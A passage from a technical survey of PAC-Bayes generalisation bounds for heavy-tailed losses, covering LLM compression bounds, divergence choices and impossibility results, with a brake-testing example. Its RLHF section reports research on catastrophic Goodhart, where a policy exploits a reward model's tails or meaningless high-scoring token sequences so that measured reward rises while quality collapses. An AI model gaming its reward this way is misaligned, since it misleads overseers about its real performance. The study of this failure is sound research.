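The usual proof would need an upper limit on the numerator. Holland applies Hoeffding's inequality to the robust estimate, but because the scale s grows as √n, the limit this gives on the estimate's fluctuations does not shrink with the sample size. That limit is enough to control the denominator but not the numerator, which has an extra factor of √n. The ratio ν_n therefore stays in the bound. It appears as ν_n − 1 because the proof uses the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, so the smaller quantity ln ν_n could replace it.

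Nobody can compute ν_n from the sample, because it contains the unknown risks. Holland warns that it may grow with n, which would slow or prevent convergence. ν_n would do no harm if the robust estimate were at least as large as the risk for the hypotheses that the prior favours, but Holland observes that anyone who knew such a prior would not need to learn. Holland sees this as a limitation of the standard PAC-Bayes argument under heavy tails. Alquier writes that he does not know whether the resulting rates are better or worse than those from truncation.

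For a countable class, Holland has a simpler theorem without ν_n. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every hypothesis satisfies

$$L(h)\;\le\;\hat L_g(h)+\sqrt{\frac{2M(h)\left(\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}{n}}$$

Each hypothesis has its own second moment M(h) and its own scale. (The scale has to use ln(1/(P(h)δ)), not the ln(1/δ) in Holland's statement.)

We can also avoid ν_n for arbitrary priors and posteriors by applying the change of measure to the influence function directly. Since e^(−g(u)) is at most 1 − u + u²/2, the quantity

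$$\exp\left(\frac{nL(h)}{s}-\sum_{i=1}^ng\left(\frac{\ell(h,z_i)}{s}\right)-\frac{nM}{2s^2}\right)$$

has an expectation of at most 1 for every hypothesis. Writing λ for 1/s, the standard proof gives

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L_g(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda n}+\frac{\lambda M}{2}$$

This bound replaces the ordinary average in the second-moment bound of Rivasplata and colleagues with the robust estimate. For non-negative losses, Holland's version of L̂_g is never larger than L̂, so the new bound is at least as tight. It doesn't require a third moment or a separate cap on the risk, but the user must again fix λ in advance.

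### Giving a language model's loss a maximum

The tail of a language model's log-loss follows no known simple law. The HYPE condition does not help much either, because the model's maximum loss K(h) is finite but grows exponentially with the number of layers, as Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*.

They instead cap the loss with the uniform mixture introduced earlier, which they call prediction smoothing. For V tokens and a uniform part of weight α, the loss in bits lies in an interval of width

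$$\Delta=\log_2\left(1+\frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right)$$

Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most −log₂(1 − α), which is 0.015 bits for α = 0.01. A larger α narrows the interval but worsens the predictions. The user can choose α after training if the model's description includes α.

Lotfi and colleagues' bound is a compression bound. A model that fits into a file of C bits gets a prior weight of about 2^(−C), and the posterior puts all its weight on the trained model. The KL divergence is then about C ln 2. The bound is therefore a special case of PAC-Bayes that covers a single deterministic model instead of one drawn at random from the posterior.

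To make the file small enough, they trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture by adjusting only a small number of coordinates. They treated each document as one example, because the tokens within a document are not independent. For a network with 124 million parameters, the bound was 12.12 bits per token. This was non-vacuous, because random guessing gives log₂V, or 15.62. The network's loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2 of the same size, and the text it generated was often ungrammatical. The bound for the ordinary network was 70.76 bits.

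*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an example. It keeps compression and smoothing but uses Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to martingales. The much larger sample allows milder compression, and the paper obtains non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. For 70 billion parameters stored at 2 bits each, 1.2 trillion tokens and α = 0.01, its formula adds a little over 4 bits per token to the empirical loss, while random guessing with LLaMA2's vocabulary gives a loss of 15 bits per token.

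Token-level bounds of this kind limit the expected loss on a newly drawn next token after a context from the training data, but do not cover new contexts. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the LLaMA2 result applies to a 2-bit version of the model, not to the original.

The bound in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* also combines compression with a martingale inequality, but the inequality takes account of how much the loss varies. Let C now be the code length per training token, in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The terms added to the empirical loss are

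$$C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+\text{the loss from storing the weights less precisely}$$

where Σ measures the variation of the loss on the sample. The paper gives a typical case with 20 training tokens and 3 bits per parameter, so that C is about 1/9. The four terms add up to about 1.8 nats, compared with an empirical loss of 2 nats and nearly 11 for random guessing.

The √(2C) term is part of the penalty for smoothing. The paper calls it pessimistic and suggests that a different treatment of the unbounded loss might remove it. The term can be removed without changing that treatment by keeping the exact minimum over α from the paper's argument, (1 + C)ln(1 + C) − C ln C, which it replaced with the simpler √(2C). For C = 1/9 the exact value is 0.36 nats instead of 0.47, and for C = 0.001 it is 0.008 instead of 0.045.

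The tightest bounds of this kind come from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*. They put a shorter code into the same martingale bound:

1. A student model generates many candidate batches of training data, using random numbers that anybody can reproduce.
2. A teacher model, trained on real data, picks one batch in such a way that the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution.
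3. The code records only the number of the chosen batch, which takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student.
4. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats.

Anyone with the list of numbers can rebuild the student exactly. The length of the list depends on how much the teacher and student disagree, not on the number of parameters. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the list takes about 1 bit per parameter, and this figure falls as models grow. If Σ is 0.27, the bound adds about 0.7 nats to the empirical loss. Storing every parameter in 4 bits would add 2.1 nats, even if the lower precision did not make the model worse.

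Qiu and colleagues call the result a PAC-Bayes bound, which is correct in the same special sense as for the other compression bounds. The bound covers the student, not the teacher. Finding the list would take exponential time, so they only calculate an upper limit on its expected length and show that the actual length is usually close to it.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes bounds to the choice of a prompt instead of the weights. A prompt is far smaller than a network, but a uniform prior still gives loose bounds on small samples. For a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the KL divergence is 216. With 200 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound adds about 0.74 to the training loss. The paper therefore uses more informative priors.

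The bounds for smoothed models do not cover the original model. In the example with C = 1/9, the best α is 0.1, so if the smoothed model were used to generate text, one token in ten would be random. The original model has nearly the same loss on the sample, but its expected loss could still be infinite. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* also notes that log-loss on natural text may matter less than the quality of the text a model produces.

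### Costs above the cap

Capping the recorded cost of a brake failure doesn't change its actual cost. The 10-million-euro accidents described earlier happen to one disc in 100,000, so they add 100 euros per disc to the true risk. With a cap of 200 euros, they add only 0.2 cents to the capped risk. A bound on the capped risk therefore gives no information about whether such accidents happen, however large the sample.

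Only E_a protects against the remaining costs. If the manufacturer derives it from a root-mean-square cost of 100 euros, E_a is 12.5 euros, while the true excess is almost 100. The advantage of the split is that E_a can come from a source other than the sample, such as national accident records. If those records confirm the accident rate and the maximum cost, E_a is at most 100 euros plus whatever ordinary errors cost above the cap, compared with the 2,700 euros that the second-moment bound allowed.

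The robust estimate has a similar weakness. If a sample of 1,000 discs contains an accident, the ordinary average rises by 10,000 euros. Any bound that uses this average then far exceeds the 40-euro cost of manual inspection, even if the assumed M is much too small. The capped average rises by only 20 cents and the robust estimate by about 1.20 euros, so a manufacturer relying on either could replace manual inspection with the automatic test despite having an accident in its own records.

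That accident is also strong evidence against the assumption. If the root-mean-square cost were 100 euros, the chance of a 10-million-euro loss among 1,000 discs would be at most one in ten million. Neither the capped average nor the robust estimate shows this conflict, so the engineers have to look for it in the original losses.

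## Replacing the KL divergence when tails are heavy

Other methods keep the ordinary average instead of limiting extreme losses, and replace the KL divergence with another measure of the distance between posterior and prior. They need no exponential moment, so they can bound the gap between risk and empirical risk in both directions even when the tails are heavy. This replacement is unnecessary for an upper bound on the risk of a non-negative loss, because the second-moment bounds already give one with the KL divergence.

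### Why the KL divergence needs an exponential moment

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives no information about the posterior average of a function φ if the prior average of e^φ is infinite. No other inequality can bound the posterior average in terms of the KL divergence either, because a posterior very close to the prior in KL can have a very different average of φ.

Suppose that φ, the gap between risk and empirical risk, is 100,000 euros for a few hypotheses and zero for the rest. The prior gives those few a total weight of one in a million, and the posterior gives them one in a thousand. The average gap rises from 10 cents to 100 euros, but the KL divergence is only

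$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001}+0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999}\approx0.0059$$

The brake manufacturer's posterior has a KL divergence of 0.78, over a hundred times as large. In the table, the extreme gap B has prior weight (100/B)² and posterior weight 100/B, so the root-mean-square gap under the prior and the average gap under the posterior are both 100 euros in every row.

| Extreme gap in euros | Prior weight | Posterior weight | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
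|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 0.0059 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.00082 | 1.00 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00011 | 1.00 |

Raising the weight of a value B from p to q adds about q ln(q/p) to the KL divergence and about qB to the average, so the divergence added per unit increase in the average is about ln(q/p)/B. If the prior weight p falls exponentially as B grows, ln(1/p) grows in proportion to B and this ratio stays above zero. If p falls more slowly, the ratio goes to zero. Exponentially falling tails are also the ones with a finite exponential moment, which is why the KL divergence and the exponential moment appear together. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily large mean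 and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. For light tails, a small KL divergence keeps the means close.

The chi-squared divergence in the last column averages the squared ratio of posterior to prior:

$$\chi^2(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[\left(\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right)^2\right]-1$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the posterior and prior averages of φ differ by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of φ under the prior. This bound requires only that φ have finite variance under the prior, and it holds with equality in the two-point example.

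### Hölder's inequality instead of the change of measure

Alquier and Guedj (2016), in *Simpler PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Hostile Data*, built a PAC-Bayes bound on this idea, extending a proof that Luc Bégin and colleagues had used for bounded losses. Choose a moment of order p > 1 and let p′ = p/(p − 1). With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

$$|L(Q)-\hat L(Q)|\;\le\;\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}\big[|L(h)-\hat L(h)|^p\big]}{\delta}\right)^{1/p}\left(\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[\left(\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right)^{p'}\right]\right)^{1/p'}$$

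The proof takes three steps:

1. The left-hand side is at most the prior average of |L(h) − L̂(h)| times Q(h)/P(h).
2. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, separates this product into a moment of the gap and a moment of the ratio.
3. The moment of the gap no longer involves Q, so Markov's inequality bounds it for all posteriors at once.

For p = 2 and independent examples, the expected squared gap is the variance of the loss divided by n. If s² is the prior average of the variance, the bound becomes

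$$|L(Q)-\hat L(Q)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{s^2\,\big(1+\chi^2(Q\|P)\big)}{n\delta}}$$

For linear regression with squared error, the conditions require only that the inputs, outcomes and prior have finite fourth moments. Every Gaussian prior qualifies, whatever its width, while the earlier regression bounds that relied on exponential moments excluded some Gaussian priors.

A bad hypothesis also loosens this bound less than it loosens the HYPE bound. Its variance contributes in proportion to its prior weight, so a weight of one in a million is enough to make brake test D harmless, compared with around 10⁻¹⁵⁰ under the HYPE bound.

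The examples need not be independent, because the proof uses only the variance of the sample average. Suppose the costs of neighbouring discs have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further disc. The variance of the average is then at most three times what it would be for independent discs, and the added term grows by a factor of at most √3. For unbounded losses, Alquier and Guedj control the covariances with mixing coefficients, which measure how quickly the dependence between past and future values fades. Their main example is predicting a stationary time series from its previous value, with squared error. The bound for this example requires a finite sixth moment, and they believe it is the first PAC-Bayes bound for a time series without bounded values or exponential moments. It bounds the ordinary risk, unlike the supermartingale bounds for dependent data.

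### The price in δ and in divergence

If the standard deviation of the cost is 100 euros for every test, the brake manufacturer's added term is 21.5 euros. The second-moment bound with the ideal λ gives 8.7 euros for a root-mean-square cost of 100 euros. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.05% raises the first figure to 215 euros and the second to only 12.9. Part of this difference is unavoidable with a two-sided bound on the ordinary average.

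The bound depends on δ through the factor δ^(−1/p), so using higher moments makes it grow more slowly as δ shrinks. For sub-Gaussian losses and a finite class, Alquier and Guedj let p grow with ln(1/δ) and recover the usual logarithmic dependence on 1/δ.

The divergence is often a bigger problem. If the prior is uniform over N hypotheses and the posterior puts all its mass on one of them, the KL divergence is ln N but 1 + χ² is N. With a million hypotheses and the manufacturer's other numbers, the added term is about 14,100 euros, compared with 18.3 euros for the second-moment bound.

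For two Gaussians with the same variance, whose means are r standard deviations apart, both divergences have simple formulas:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{r^2}{2},\qquad1+\chi^2(Q\|P)=e^{r^2}=e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$$

The table gives the added terms for 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a root-mean-square loss of 100 euros.

| Distance r | KL divergence | 1 + χ² | Second-moment bound with KL, in euros | Chi-squared bound, in euros |
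|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 23 |
| 2 | 2 | 55 | 10.0 | 104 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8,100 | 12.2 | 1,270 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 17.6 | 3.8 million |

The chi-squared bound is useless at the much larger KL divergences of trained neural networks. It can also be infinite when the KL divergence is small. For Gaussians, it is infinite if the posterior has at least twice the prior's variance in any direction, although doubling the variance in one direction adds only 0.15 to the KL divergence.

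The Rényi divergence connects the two measures. For an order α > 1, it is

$$D_\alpha(Q\|P)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[\left(\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right)^\alpha\right]$$

The Rényi divergence of order α never decreases as α rises, approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. The second factor in Alquier and Guedj's theorem is exp(D_{p′}/p), so the bound grows exponentially with the divergence. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) derives factors of the same form from the data-processing inequality and interprets them as the penalty for changing the measure. For the Gaussians above, the factor is exp(KL/(p − 1)). At r = 5, a known fourth moment of the gap would reduce it from 268,000 to 65.

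Alquier and Guedj also find the posterior that minimises their bound. For p = 2, its probabilities are proportional to P(h) times the amount by which L̂(h) falls below a threshold, and hypotheses above the threshold get no weight. The Gibbs posterior gives some weight to every hypothesis the prior allows. Suppose that, for every small γ, the prior puts a weight of at least γ^d on hypotheses within γ of the smallest empirical risk, where d is roughly the number of parameters. The bound then exceeds the smallest empirical risk by an amount of order n^(−1/(d+2)). With ten parameters, halving this excess takes 4,096 times as much data. Alquier and Guedj concede that their rates are often suboptimal, and present the bound as a tool for settings where no other existed.

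### Sub-Weibull losses

A polynomial moment is a weak assumption, and many heavy-tailed losses satisfy a stronger one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study sub-Weibull variables, for which

$$\mathbb{P}(|X|\ge t)\;\le\;2\exp\left(-\left(\frac t\tau\right)^\theta\right)$$

for every t > 0. The scale τ is measured in the units of the loss, and the tail index θ determines how fast the tail falls. An index of 2 gives sub-Gaussian tails and an index of 1 exponential ones. Below 1, the tails are heavy and the exponential moment can be infinite, but all ordinary moments remain finite. Power-law tails, such as those of the infinite-variance costs considered earlier, are too heavy for any θ.

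The Donsker–Varadhan inequality still works for |X|^θ, whose exponential moment is finite at a suitable scale. The KL divergence fails here because, when θ is below 1, a bound on the average of |X|^θ does not limit the average of |X|.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a rule for selecting one of N independent Weibull variables. The rule picks the largest with probability 1/ln N and otherwise picks one at random. For θ = 1/2, each variable has mean 2, but the selected one averages about 17 when N is a million and about 31 when N is a trillion. The mutual information between the choice and the data, which is an expected KL divergence, stays below 1 throughout.

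They replace the KL divergence with a shifted-log divergence:

$$D_\theta^{\log}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\left(\ln\Big(\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}+A\Big)\right)^{1/\theta}\right]$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio itself. Raising the logarithm to the power 1/θ makes large ratios count for more, and the heavier the tail, the larger the power. The constant A ≥ 1 keeps the logarithm non-negative, but it also makes the quantity positive when Q equals P. For any non-negative function r, their main lemma states that

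$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[r(h)]\;\le\;2^{1/\theta}D_\theta^{\log}(Q\|P)+\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[e^{r(h)^\theta}\right]$$

provided that A is large enough. For θ = 1/2 it must be at least 9,216. They also show that the shifted-log divergence is at most (D_α(Q‖P) + C)^(1/θ), where C depends on α, θ and A. For α = 2, this follows from Jensen's inequality.

The April 2026 version of the paper includes a PAC-Bayes theorem for sub-Weibull losses, which the August version leaves out. We can derive a bound of this kind from the inequality behind the lemma. Suppose that, for every hypothesis, the expectation of exp((|L(h) − L̂(h)|/τ_n)^θ) is at most 2. Markov's inequality limits its prior average to 2/δ. Multiplying the ratio Q/P by 2/δ before applying the inequality moves δ inside the logarithm, and Jensen's inequality then gives, for θ below 1 and with probability at least 1 − δ,

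$$|L(Q)-\hat L(Q)|\;\le\;\tau_n\left\{\left[2\ln\left(\frac{2\,(1+\chi^2(Q\|P))}{\delta}+A\right)\right]^{1/\theta}+1\right\}$$

for every posterior Q. For independent examples, τ_n shrinks as 1/√n once the sample is large, with a constant that depends on θ.

The chi-squared divergence and δ now both enter through a logarithm. When the distance between two Gaussians increases from one to five standard deviations, the factor in braces grows about tenfold for θ = 1/2, while √(1 + χ²) grows about 160,000-fold. But the factor is large from the start, and for the brake manufacturer's posterior it is 335, mostly because of A. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the exponential of half the power, instead of using the lemma, would reduce it to about 25.

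### Rewards for language models

The same change of measure appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model on human ratings, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they usually penalise the KL divergence between the new model and the original one. The original model corresponds to the prior, and the reward corresponds to φ.

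If the rewards of the original model's responses are heavy-tailed, the KL penalty need not restrain the new model. Like the posterior in the two-point example, the new model can produce responses with extreme rewards slightly more often while barely changing its KL divergence. The average reward can then grow without limit while the true quality of the responses is no better than before, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true quality, and the quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty does raise the quality without limit. The theorem for heavy tails proves that bad models with a small KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them.

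Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama model looked approximately normally distributed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Producing the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

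Zhang and colleagues propose penalising the Rényi divergence instead. A model that maximises expected reward under a KL limit reweights responses by the exponential of the reward, which is impossible if the exponential moment is infinite. Under a Rényi limit of order 2, the weight is the amount by which the reward exceeds a threshold, just as in Alquier and Guedj's best posterior. If the centred reward is sub-Weibull with scale τ, the increase in expected reward is at most

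$$\tau\left(\big[2\,(D_\alpha+C)\big]^{1/\theta}+2\right)$$

This rules out an unlimited increase, but the bound is large. With α = 2 and the smallest permitted A, the bound at zero divergence is already 335τ for θ = 1/2 and about 12 million τ for θ = 1/4. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is √χ² times the standard deviation, so it is zero when the models are identical. Both inequalities bound the measured reward, not the quality of the responses.

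Their main experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, a reward model with 0.5 billion, and a stronger reward model with 1.7 billion as the judge. They trained for up to 1,500 steps on prompts from a set of 50,000, with four responses per prompt, and evaluated the model on 128 held-out prompts every ten steps. Since ordinary rewards looked light-tailed, they raised the absolute value of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses and turns a sub-Gaussian reward into a sub-Weibull one with θ between 1/5 and 1/3.

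With the KL penalty and transformed rewards, the training reward generally kept rising, but the judge's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the judge's score typically rose and levelled off. The August version adds an experiment in which a model attacks an 8-billion-parameter reward model by searching for meaningless token sequences that score highly. The experiment used 5,000 prompts and eight responses per prompt. A second reward model's score again rose and then fell with the KL penalty, but not with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

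These results do not show whether the type of penalty or its strength prevented the collapse. Every run used the same penalty coefficient, and the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. A KL penalty with a larger coefficient might have prevented the collapse too.

The evidence on the tails is also limited. To show how much heavier the transformation made them, Zhang and colleagues report that the average of exp(−0.4 × reward) rose from 1.80 to 5.77 million in the KL run with power 8. Because of the negative sign, this average measures very low rewards, whereas catastrophic Goodhart requires very high ones. As a robustness check, they added random Weibull noise to the rewards but list no KL run for comparison. The noise has mean zero for every response, so no model can raise its expected reward by exploiting it.

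### Wasserstein distance

Hölder's inequality and the shifted-log divergence both depend on the ratio of posterior to prior, whereas the Wasserstein distance W(Q, P) depends on how far apart the hypotheses are. It is the smallest average distance we must move probability to turn P into Q. It stays finite even if the posterior puts all its weight on one hypothesis with zero prior probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

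The distance limits a change in averages only for functions that do not vary too quickly. Viallard, Haddouche and colleagues (2023), in *Learning via Wasserstein-Based High Probability Generalisation Bounds*, therefore assume a Lipschitz loss: for some constant J, the losses of two hypotheses on the same example differ by at most J times the distance between them. The gap L(h) − L̂(h) then changes by at most 2J per unit of distance. A result called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality limits the posterior's average gap to the prior's average gap plus 2J W(Q, P). The prior is fixed, so a second-moment argument with Ville's inequality can bound its gap. For a non-negative loss and a single prior, with probability at least 1 − δ,

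$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+2J\,W(Q,P)+\sqrt{\frac{2M\ln\frac1\delta}{n}}$$

Here M is an upper bound on the second moment averaged over the prior, and no moment condition on the posterior is required. The loss can be heavy-tailed. For example, if h is a forecast of a cost z and the loss is |h − z|, then J = 1 and it is enough for z to have finite variance.

The distance term does not shrink as the sample grows. If the prior puts all its weight on a forecast of 100 euros and the posterior on 103, the term is 6 euros for any sample size. *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2022) gives an earlier bound whose distance term shrinks as 1/√n, but that bound requires bounded losses and a squared gap whose Lipschitz constant falls as 1/n.

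Viallard and colleagues instead split the sample into parts and give each part a prior trained on the others. With more data, these priors can approach the posterior, which reduces the distances. But splitting makes the last term of the bound larger, because it has to account for every part. With √n equal parts, this term shrinks only as about n^(−1/4), and with n parts it does not shrink.

The Lipschitz condition excludes many important losses. Squared error satisfies it only if predictions and outcomes are bounded. For neural networks, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) notes that known bounds on the Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights are usually very loose. A pass-or-reject decision can violate the condition. Suppose a brake test rejects discs with cracks longer than 2 millimetres. Raising the threshold to 2.1 millimetres lets through a disc with a 2.05-millimetre crack,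 and the loss on that disc may jump from zero to 10 million euros. An arbitrarily small change in the threshold can cause the same jump, so no finite J is large enough.

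## What a sample without a disaster cannot rule out

Every method so far requires the user to supply a number, such as a maximum loss, a tail parameter or a limit on a moment. A better proof cannot remove this requirement, because distributions with very different risks can produce the same sample, and a valid bound must allow for the worst of them.

### A loss with two values

Suppose the loss of a hypothesis is C with probability p and zero otherwise, so its risk is pC. A sample of n independent examples contains no disaster with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability exceeds δ whenever

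$$p\;<\;1-\delta^{1/n}\;\approx\;\frac{\ln\frac1\delta}{n}$$

Suppose a hypothesis has loss C with probability p and loss 0 otherwise, where p is small enough that a sample of all zeros has probability above δ. Its risk is pC. Let B₀ be the value of a risk bound on a sample of zeros. If B₀ were less than pC, the bound would fail with probability above δ. A bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ therefore needs B₀ ≥ pC for every such pair (p, C) that its assumptions allow. This applies to PAC-Bayes bounds too, because the prior and the posterior can both put all their weight on this one hypothesis.

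For 1,000 discs and δ = 0.05, the threshold for p is 0.3%. If the brake manufacturer knows only that no disc can cost more than 10 million euros, a valid bound must be at least 29,900 euros per disc, even after 1,000 cost-free discs. The Seeger–Langford bound, with a KL divergence of zero, gives about 71,000 euros. Any method would need at least 749,000 cost-free discs to give a bound below 40 euros, the cost of a manual inspection. If C has no limit, pC can be arbitrarily large for the same p, so the bound must be infinite.

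No sample size makes the approximate confidence limits in statistics textbooks reliable for every disaster probability p. These limits add a multiple of the estimated standard error to the average. On a sample of zeros both are zero, so the upper limit is zero euros. The central limit theorem justifies such limits for each fixed distribution with finite variance once the sample is large enough. The size needed depends on p, and for every sample size there is a p small enough to make a sample of zeros likely.

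### The theorem of Bahadur and Savage

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved the general result for any collection of distributions with finite means that is closed under mixing and in which every real number occurs as a mean. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, goes through the theorem and its corollaries. Even if we know that the mean is one of two given values, we cannot effectively determine which from any sample. The theorem also covers sampling plans in which we decide after each observation whether to continue, as long as we eventually stop.

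Non-negative losses don't satisfy the last condition, because their means cannot be negative, but the part of the argument about upper bounds still works. Take any loss distribution F and, with probability p, replace each loss with a constant C. The new distribution has a risk of at least pC, and with probability (1 − p)^n a sample of n losses contains only draws from F. If p shrinks toward zero while pC stays equal to a large number K, the samples become almost indistinguishable from samples of F, but the risk is still at least K. A valid bound must therefore be at least K with probability at least 1 − δ when the data come from F. Since K was arbitrary, the bound must be infinite with at least that probability. By the same argument, a bound that is always finite fails with probability close to 1 for some distributions.

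*Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) attributes the theorem to the same kind of approximation, in which distributions with a different mean can come arbitrarily close to any given distribution. Later methods avoid this problem by restricting the distributions they consider. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) assumes that values lie in a known finite interval, and *Can we have it all?* (2025) assumes limits on moments.

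A lower bound on the risk is much easier to get. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, show how much a sample can establish when we know only that the observations are non-negative. To test whether the mean is at most m, they use the largest value, over t between 0 and 1, of

$$\prod_{i=1}^n\left(1-t+t\,\frac{X_i}{m}\right)$$

For a fixed t, this is the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 euro and stakes a fraction t each time on the observations exceeding m on average. If the mean is at most m, the gambler reaches 1/δ euros with probability at most δ, by Markov's inequality. Zhu and Duchi prove that this guarantee still holds when the best t is chosen after seeing the data, as Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003.

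If one disc among 1,000 causes a 10-million-euro accident and the others cost nothing, the statistical test shows with 95% confidence that the mean cost is above 187 euros. Without any assumption about the tail, one accident is therefore enough to establish that the automatic test costs more than manual inspection, but no number of accident-free discs can establish that it costs less. Zhu and Duchi mention certifying that mean expenditure stays within a budget as a possible use of their method. That would require an upper limit on expenditure. If expenditure is only known to be non-negative, the statistical test can only show that the mean exceeds the budget.

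### Adding a limit on a moment

Now suppose the user can guarantee that the second moment is at most M. For the two-point loss this means pC² ≤ M, so the largest possible C is √(M/p), and the risk is then √(pM). This increases with p, so the worst case is the most frequent disaster that a sample can still miss with probability δ. Setting p to its threshold gives

$$B_0\;\ge\;\sqrt{M\left(1-\delta^{1/n}\right)}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{M\ln\frac1\delta}{n}}$$

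If the KL divergence is zero and λ is ideal, the second-moment bound on the same sample is √(2M ln(1/δ)/n), which is larger by a factor of only √2. For a root-mean-square cost of 100 euros and 1,000 discs, the bound is 7.7 euros, compared with 5.5 euros for the smaller value.

The worst case here is a cost of about 1,830 euros that affects 0.3% of discs. A 10-million-euro accident adds at most a tenth of a cent to the risk, because assuming M = 10,000 square euros limits its probability to one in ten billion. If M is 10⁹ square euros, as the accidents in the earlier examples require, no valid bound based on M alone can fall below 1,730 euros on a sample of zeros. Most of the 2,700 euros in the second-moment bound is therefore unavoidable without further information from the user.

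When every cost in the sample is zero, a simple method attains the limit exactly. It counts the discs with any cost, computes the exact binomial upper limit q for their frequency, and uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the risk by √(Mq). If no disc has a cost, q is 1 − δ^(1/n). When many discs have small costs, however, q is large and the resulting bound is worse than the second-moment bound.

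The two-point argument also explains the KL term. Suppose there are N hypotheses, each with its own independent disaster of probability p, and the prior is uniform. After seeing the sample, the learner puts all the posterior weight on a hypothesis without a disaster, if there is one. For small δ, such a hypothesis exists with probability above δ if p is below about (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n. A bound that depends only on the chosen hypothesis's losses and its KL divergence, which is ln N, must therefore be at least about

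$$\sqrt{\frac{M\left(\ln N+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}{n}}$$

This is again smaller than the second-moment bound by a factor of √2. For a million hypotheses and the manufacturer's other numbers, the two values are about 13 and 18 euros.

For heavier tails, suppose only that the moment of order 1 + ε is at most M_{1+ε}, with ε between 0 and 1. The largest possible C is then (M_{1+ε}/p)^(1/(1+ε)), and the same steps give

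$$B_0\;\gtrsim\;M_{1+\varepsilon}^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}\left(\frac{\ln\frac1\delta}{n}\right)^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

The lower limit and Aminian's bounds both shrink at the rate n^(−ε/(1+ε)), so no method can achieve a faster rate under this assumption. With a KL divergence of zero, the one-sided upper bound for infinite variance is ((1 + ε)/ε)^(ε/(1+ε)) times the lower limit, a factor that never exceeds 1.45. As ε goes to zero, the lower limit approaches M₁. If the user can guarantee only a limit on the risk itself, a sample of zeros cannot tighten that limit.

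### What the lower bounds for estimating a mean add

The two-point argument concerns upper bounds on a non-negative loss. Statisticians have studied the related question of how accurately any method can estimate the mean of a variable that may also be negative.

*Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (Catoni, 2010) shows that for any estimator and any variance v, there is a Gaussian distribution with variance v whose mean the estimator misses by at least z√(v/n), in one direction or the other, with probability at least δ. A standard Gaussian exceeds z with probability δ, and for small δ, z is close to √(2 ln(1/δ)). This limit comes from ordinary fluctuations, not from an unseen disaster. The table compares it with the two-point limit and the second-moment bound for 1,000 examples, with σ and √M both equal to 100 euros.

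| δ | Two-point limit | Gaussian limit | Second-moment bound, KL = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
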